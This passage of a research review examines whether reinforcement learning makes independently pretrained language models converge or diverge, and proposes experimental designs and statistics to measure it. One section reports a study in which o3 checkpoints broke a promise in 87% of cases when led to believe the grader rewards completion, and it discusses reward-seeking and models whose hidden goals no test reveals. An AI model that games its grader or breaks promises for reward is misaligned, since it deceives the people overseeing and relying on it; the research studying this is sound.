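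These models share about 99% of their pretraining, so the comparison shows only that a difference in the last 1% can be enough to change how a model responds to RL. Models from different developers differ far more, but some of their differences could offset one another, so we can't estimate from this experiment how large the effect would be between them.

### Whether RL teaches every model to seek reward

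The evidence so far suggests that RL leaves models as different from one another as they were, or makes them more different. The argument that RL makes models converge depends on reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader (whatever process scores its responses) rewards. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intended, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

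In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes. They made two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise.

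The checkpoints came from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The trend was similar on average in 14 programming tests that used mostly harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. When the documents instead described a conflict between two authorities that were not graders, the models' choices changed little during RL. This control makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to any document they had trained on.

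However, the o3 checkpoints all come from one training run. They show that RL moved this model towards seeking reward, which is a form of drift, but not that a second run would do the same. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour elsewhere. For example, Anthropic reported that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. This suggests the tendency is not unique to OpenAI's models, though nobody measured it in Claude with the same test.

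*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in another lineage by applying the method to public Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. OpenAI's run was probably much longer and more varied, so the two results may be compatible. But the Olmo result rules out the simplest version of the claim, that any RLVR makes any model noticeably more reward-seeking.

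### Why varied training might favour one strategy

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how training pressures make a trait more or less common. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model.

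An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. A model can handle each type of task with a trick that works only on that type, or with a general strategy that works on all of them. The general strategy is initially a million times less likely than each trick. Training has 1,000 updates, split equally among the task types, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that works on its task type by 1.02.

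| Types of task | Updates per trick | Updates for general strategy | Final weight of general strategy relative to each trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 55 |

With one type of task, training strengthens the trick and the general strategy equally, so the trick stays stronger. With ten types, only a tenth of the updates strengthen each trick, while all of them strengthen the general strategy. If developers train on increasingly varied tasks, models from separate lineages could all end up using the general strategy.

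The starting point still matters. If the general strategy is a hundred times rarer at the start in a second base model, its final relative weight after training on ten types of task is 0.55, so the tricks still outweigh it there, though not in the first model. With 20 types, the general strategy outweighs the tricks in both models. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off, in which greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasizes the starting point, describing "rich-get-richer" dynamics in RL. When the tasks are varied enough for the general strategy to outweigh the tricks in one lineage but not in another, the same RL would make the two diverge.

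The example also assumes that a strategy learned on one type of task carries over fully to the others and works as well as each trick does. If a model had to learn to seek reward separately in every setting, the advantage would disappear.

Models that share the strategy may still act differently. The two copies of the later o3 checkpoint came from the same run and differed only in what they had learned from the added documents about graders and leadership. One broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%, whereas the copies of the earlier checkpoint were only 16 percentage points apart. If two developers' models both learn to seek reward but hold different beliefs about what graders want, learning that shared strategy could make their behaviour diverge further.

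### What reward fixes and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning can change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and gave actions a trait that didn't affect reward but was correlated with the quality that did. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

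Such side effects can bring lineages together or push them apart, depending on whether the correlation is the same in both. Suppose two base models each solve half of a set of problems and use a confident tone in half of their responses. The first sounds confident in 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the second in 40% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. RL raises both to 90% accuracy without otherwise changing how they write right or wrong answers. The first model now sounds confident in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of responses, and the second in 42%. The same reward has created a 16-point gap. If both had started like the first model, both would have moved to 58%.

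Admitting failure is different because failed attempts all receive the same low score, so admitting failure can't be correlated with reward among them. Selection then doesn't consistently favor or discourage disclosure, and chance has more influence. This probably explains why some of the 20 runs disclosed failure more often than their base model and others less often, while all of them learned to solve similar numbers of problems.

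Two models could also learn equally good reasoning but express it in increasingly different and unusual wording. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proves that RLVR allows a model's language to move arbitrarily far from human language, whereas SFT does not. The theorem does not show that two models will diverge in this way. In the paper's experiments, this drift from human language appeared when the model had to learn reasoning that its base model could not already produce.

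RL can also leave a difference between models unchanged. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses, so it gets no signal when all the responses earn the same reward. Mendi and Bent found this on prompts where the model confidently chose the wrong action every time. Rewarding a behavior directly has the same limit. Feng and colleagues could restore failure reporting in programming tasks this way while some responses still contained it, but not after it had disappeared from the samples. If one lineage always does something on a given prompt and another never does, rewarding that behavior would do little to bring them together, at least on that prompt.

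RL therefore produces the most consistent results across runs for behaviours that earn reward directly and that every base model already shows some of the time. Habits tied to an explicit cue can also survive RL reliably, as the marker experiment shows. Unrewarded behaviours with weak cues are the most likely to differ between runs, and some of these can matter for safety. Reward-seeking could become a partial exception if varied training rewards it everywhere, but only experiments that apply the same RL to several lineages can establish that.

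## Which measures could detect RL pulling independent models apart

Rates of specific behaviours and distributions of short final answers are the measures most likely to show whether RL pulls separate lineages apart. Crosscoders can suggest which behaviours to count. Representational similarity scores can rule out some large changes but easily miss small ones that matter, and weight distance is almost useless here. With any of these measures, researchers need several pretraining runs and several RL runs from each. The main open model suites offer either several pretraining runs or several RL runs, but not both.

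### The experiment

The simplest design starts with several separate lineages, which are models pretrained on the same data recipe with different random seeds. A researcher measures the distances between them, runs one RL recipe several times from each, and measures the distances again. The distances between repeated RL runs from the same starting model give the noise floor. Because all the models share a tokenizer, the researcher can also compare their next-token predictions, which is usually impossible with models from different companies.

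*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released models from 25 pretraining runs of BERT, a small language model, and recommended this kind of paired comparison. Each RL-trained model is compared with its own base, so quirks the base already had don't count as effects of RL.

The design also needs an SFT arm, in which copies of the same base models train on the same problems until they match the RL models' accuracy. If SFT pushes the lineages apart just as much, the cause is further training in general. However, training every model on one teacher's solutions should draw the lineages together, which would make RL appear to push them apart by comparison. A second SFT arm, in which each model trains on its own correct answers, avoids this problem.

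### What the open suites offer

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. This provides many independent models to compare, but they may be too weak for RL. At every size, they did no better than chance on four of eight tests, and RL can only reinforce correct answers that a model sometimes gives.

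*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 data recipes, with three seeds each. Only the largest size has three complete runs per recipe, because at smaller sizes the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the training. Three runs per recipe are few, but with 25 recipes a researcher could compare the effect of changing the data with the effect of changing the seed.

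RL might not work on these models, which trained on at most 100 billion tokens. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran RL from different checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. On arithmetic word problems, rewarding correct answers added an average of 0.4 points after 34 billion tokens of pretraining and 79.5 points after 3,896 billion. RL might work on an easier task, since the 1-billion-parameter models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* learned to find greatest common divisors after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and a stage of SFT.

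Unlike the other suites, Olmo 3 includes models trained with RL. Ettinger and colleagues released RL-Zero models for mathematics, code, instruction following, general chat and a mixture of these. All of them start from the same 7-billion-parameter base, so they can show how different rewards change models that share a base, but not whether RL makes models from independent bases diverge. The release also lists no repeat runs that differ only in seed.

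Ten 7-billion-parameter models that Van der Wal and colleagues mention would suit the question better. Another group had pretrained them with different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but had not made them public.

### Four lineages with five RL runs each

Suppose a researcher does five RL runs from each of four pretraining runs and measures how often each resulting model admits that it has failed. The table gives two invented outcomes, in percent.

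| Lineage | Before RL | After RL, outcome 1 | After RL, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 18, 22, 25, 28, 32 | 13, 25, 35, 45, 57 |
| B | 44 | 33, 37, 40, 43, 47 | 20, 32, 42, 52, 64 |
| C | 46 | 43, 47, 50, 53, 57 | 26, 38, 48, 58, 70 |
| D | 50 | 58, 62, 65, 68, 72 | 33, 45, 55, 65, 77 |

The distance between two models is the gap between their rates. There are 6 pairs of bases, 150 pairs of RL models from different lineages and 40 pairs from the same lineage. Each average below is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared gap.

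| Percentage points | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-lineage distance before RL | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-lineage distance after RL | 25 | 25 |
| Excess divergence | +19 | +19 |
| Noise floor | 8 | 24 |

The excess divergence is the same in both outcomes, but it exceeds the noise floor only in outcome 1. In outcome 2, two runs from the same lineage differ almost as much as two runs from different lineages. RL has also made the models less alike in outcome 2, but they would have diverged about as much if they had all started from the same base.

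With squared gaps, the researcher can remove the noise by subtracting the average within lineages from the average between them. After RL, the average squared gap between lineages is 613 in both outcomes, while the average within lineages is 58 in outcome 1 and 584 in outcome 2. Subtracting leaves 555 in outcome 1 and 29 in outcome 2, and the square roots are about 24 and 5. The lineages' typical rates therefore moved about 18 points further apart in outcome 1 and hardly at all in outcome 2. This subtraction also works for straight-line distances with more dimensions, but not for KL divergence.

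Requiring the excess divergence to be larger than the noise floor can be too strict when the bases start far apart. If they are 40 points apart and the noise floor is 20, noise alone would raise the distance to only √(40² + 20²), or about 45, an increase of about 5 points. An excess of 12 points would be below the noise floor but more than twice the increase expected from noise.

### Why 150 pairs are not 150 observations

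All 150 cross-lineage pairs come from four pretraining runs, so if lineage D is unusual, it distorts 75 of them. This could easily happen, since two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs were outliers with sudden jumps in their training loss. An ordinary t-test on the 150 distances would treat them as independent and give a p-value that is far too small.

One remedy is to shuffle the models instead of the pairs. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) has 28 pairs from eight people, so it tests its correlations by shuffling the people's labels 10,000 times. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) has a similar problem because its tables compare every layer of two models, and neighbouring layers are not independent. It resamples blocks of neighbouring cells instead of using a t-test.

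A researcher could shuffle lineage labels to test whether the lineages furthest apart before RL are still the furthest apart afterwards. But four labels can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the p-value could not fall below 1/24, about 0.04.

Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both pretraining runs and test questions, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of results reflects uncertainty from both the runs and the questions. A researcher applying it to distances would need to use the same drawn lineages before and after RL and leave out pairs that match a lineage with itself. With only four lineages, just 35 different sets can be drawn, so the estimate would be rough.

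A standard F-test, which compares two variances, shows how much extra lineages help. With four lineages, the variance between them has to grow about ninefold to be significant at the 5% level, which means that distances have to triple. With ten lineages, distances have to grow only 1.8 times. In the worked example, the variance between the lineages' average rates grew 16-fold in outcome 1 and fourfold in outcome 2, so only outcome 1 passes. (This test assumes bell curves and ignores the pairing of each base with its descendants.)

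### How many runs are enough

The noise floor is itself an estimate. For a standard deviation calculated from n runs, the relative error is about

1 / √(2(n − 1))

The relative error of an estimated standard deviation is 50% for 3 runs and 16% for 20. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 points for two versions of RL on programming problems, each from three runs, so the true standard deviations could easily be equal. The four-by-five design gives a more precise estimate than three runs because the researcher can pool the spread within all four lineages. Its relative error is about 18% if the lineages are equally noisy.

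Single runs can be misleading. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), five repeats of the same training update made a model click a particular button in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of tests. An earlier draft had interpreted one run near zero as a limit of the method. The sign of an effect can also change between runs. Mendi and Bent measured how much a model's decisions depended on its stated reasoning, and three runs with the same reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

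*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that when runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per group, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. These figures match the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level:

runs per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The power calculation must use the standard deviation between independent runs, not between checkpoints or prompts within one run. In the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, this standard deviation was 18.9 points for admitting failure. With that much variation, five RL runs per lineage would reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more between two lineages, and detecting a 10-point gap would take 57 runs per lineage. Both figures are approximate, since *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows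 that such calculations can be inaccurate when the data violate the test's assumptions.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the training seed changed scores by about twice the sampling error from using 1,000 questions, so more test questions would not solve the problem.

With 20 RL runs, ten lineages with two runs each would probably be better than four lineages with five runs each. The smallest detectable growth in distance would fall from about threefold to 1.8-fold, while the relative error of the noise estimate would rise only from 18% to 22%. However, each lineage's average would be noisier.

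### What each measure could detect

| Measure | Requires | Treats as no difference | Can compare separate lineages? | Possible false positive | Possible false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Weights, same architecture | Neuron order, if matched first | Barely | Unmatched symmetries | Small updates that change behaviour a lot |
| Final-answer distribution | Many responses per prompt | Everything except the answer | Yes | Chance choice among right answers | Same answers for different reasons |
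| Next-token divergence | Token probabilities | Changes that leave probabilities alone | With a shared tokenizer | Text that favours one model | A few decisive tokens among thousands |
| CKA and Procrustes | Activations on the same texts | Rotation | Yes | Harmless shift in one group of texts | Changes in weak features |
| Neighbour overlap | Activations on the same texts | Changes that keep the same neighbours | Yes | Reordering of near-ties | Changes between distant groups |
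| Crosscoder | Activations and costly training | Features equally strong in both models | Yes | One shared feature split in two | Features outside its layer or dictionary |
| Response embeddings | Responses | Whatever the embedding network ignores | Yes | Differences in length or style | Rare or brief behaviours |
| Behavioural rate | Responses and a reliable judge | Everything except that behaviour | Yes | Judge lenient towards one lineage | Opposite changes that cancel out |

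Weight distance fails because RL updates are tiny compared with the distance between lineages.

Comparing final-answer distributions works well for tasks with several short correct answers, because RL can separate lineages by making a different correct answer dominant in each. Researchers need to sample many responses, since with few samples even two identical models look different, especially if their answers vary widely. RL usually reduces that variation, so this error shrinks during training, which can look like convergence. Researchers can estimate the error by comparing two sets of responses from the same model.

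Next-token divergence can show exactly where models differ, but averaging it hides the few tokens that matter most, so researchers should also report the largest divergences.

CKA is a poor choice for ruling out divergence, and Procrustes distance is better but still not very sensitive. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the components of a BERT layer one at a time, starting with the weakest. They checked when each measure's distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two networks with different seeds. CKA distance exceeded it only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when a probe's accuracy at classifying sentiment had already fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance exceeded it after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy had fallen to 70%.

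Neighbour overlap detects finer changes, and the repeated RL runs would provide the noise floor needed to interpret it. But the overlap would not show whether the changes affect behaviour.

Crosscoders are better for finding possible differences between models than for measuring distance, partly because the researcher may fix the number of model-specific features in advance. Crosscoders also need long training. On artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every type of crosscoder they tried learned model-specific concepts later than shared ones.

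Response embeddings are useful for open-ended prompts if the researcher subtracts the variation among each model's own responses. Behavioural rates are best for confirming a suspected difference, since they measure it directly and work for models of any lineage. But the researcher has to choose which behaviour to count and in which situations.

### Planting a known difference

Finding no divergence is informative only if the measure would have detected any that existed. Researchers can check this with a positive control, in which they train opposite habits into two lineages and see whether the measure detects the difference.

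Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) used the same principle in *ReSi*, a benchmark for 24 similarity measures. In one test, they added artificial clues to the training data. The clues always revealed the correct label for one group of models, were random for another, and were partly reliable for the rest. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. The texts or images used for the comparison also contained clues, so the models could respond differently.

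Feng and colleagues used SFT to teach models to open with "Thanks for the question." after one marker in the prompt but not after another, and found this habit highly reproducible. The same habit would suit a test of whether a measure can detect an effect of RL. A researcher could first use SFT to make both lineages use the phrase half the time, whichever marker appears. RL would then reward one lineage for using it only after marker A and the other for using it only after marker B.

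If each marker ends half the prompts, both models use the phrase in 50% of responses after training, so the overall rate shows no difference. Splitting the responses by marker reveals a gap of 100 percentage points. Nearly all the difference in next-token probabilities is at the first token of the response, where total variation is close to 1, so the average over a 500-token response is about 0.002. CKA on activations averaged over whole texts would probably miss this difference, as would embeddings of long responses. If the comparison prompts contain no markers, every measure could miss it.

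The researcher should also repeat the experiment with the two rules swapped between lineages, to check that the measure responds to the habit rather than to some other difference. Rewarding the rule on only a tenth or a hundredth of prompts would show how small a difference each measure can detect. As a negative control, both lineages would learn the same rule. Natural differences may be less tidy than planted ones, so a measure that passes these tests could still miss them.

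### Other reasons for models to converge or diverge

**Training data.** Lineages trained on similar data may resemble each other whatever RL does. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models and controlled how much their data or tasks overlapped. CKA usually rose with either kind of overlap. To vary the task alone, they gave two models the same images with different labels, so that one learned to name shapes and the other digits. Mutual information, which measures how strongly overlap and CKA are related, was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures come from different sets of experiments, so the ranking is uncertain, and the language models were tiny. But using the same RL problems for two lineages might make them more alike by giving them a shared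 task. Repeating the experiment with different problems of the same kind would show how much this matters.

**Reward.** If every run uses the same faulty checker, all the models may learn to exploit the same fault. A second checker with different faults would reveal this. Random rewards are another possible control, but they can sometimes improve a model themselves. Ettinger and colleagues found no improvement in Olmo 3 from random rewards, while Mao and colleagues found large gains in some runs, depending on the starting checkpoint.

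Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after midtraining began, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, its average accuracy rose from 2.5% to 3.1% and the later checkpoint's rose from 13.5% to 18.0%, so the gap grew from 11.0 to 14.9 points. When the later checkpoint had written them, the gap grew to 21.8 points. Results varied widely across the 16 runs in each group, but they suggest that training can widen an existing accuracy gap between checkpoints even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

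**Answer length.** *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that RL increased accuracy and response length across diverse open base models. But Ettinger and colleagues compared two early midtrained bases and found that responses grew longer during RL in only one. Because KL divergence adds up over a response, the lineage with longer responses could seem to have drifted further even if both had changed equally per token. Comparing only responses of similar length removes this problem, but it may also hide part of RL's effect, so researchers should report results with and without this restriction.

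An unfamiliar prompt format can distort the measurement taken before RL. Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts worked much better than standard chat templates for their base model, which had seen little special formatting. If a template makes each base model ramble differently, the base models will look far apart, and RL that only teaches the format will look like convergence. The training prompt also matters. When Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and gave random rewards, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never passed 23% without it. Researchers should therefore train all lineages with the same prompt and measure them with several prompts.

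The same number of RL steps can produce very different amounts of learning. Two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems before RL. With the same RL, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Researchers should compare lineages both after the same number of steps and at the same accuracy. If a gap appears only in the first comparison, the lineages may be changing in the same way at different speeds.

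### Differences that appear on no test

RL could give two models different goals that produce the same behaviour on every prompt researchers think to try. For example, one model might seek reward while the other shares its developers' aims. Every measure in the table except weight distance depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison, and weight distance is of little use for comparing models from different lineages. No combination of these measures can therefore prove that two models have the same goals.

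They can still support claims about a particular population of prompts. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from that population reveal no difference, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of its prompts would reveal one. This bound does not apply to other kinds of prompt.

Crosscoders can find differences between models that researchers did not anticipate. For example, when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Researchers can also change what models believe about their grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. This can make models with different motives act differently.

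Activations on ordinary text could also give early signs of differences that appear only in unusual situations. Ding and colleagues tested this with BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Among models that shared a pretraining run, distances between activations on ordinary sentences correlated with differences in accuracy on deliberately misleading sentences (rank correlation of 0.46 to 0.57).

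They then combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds, much as the proposed experiment combines pretraining and RL runs. On two other difficult tests, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.24. Part of the drop may be because accuracy varied less on those tests. Still, these results give little reason to expect activations on ordinary text to reveal hidden differences between separate lineages.
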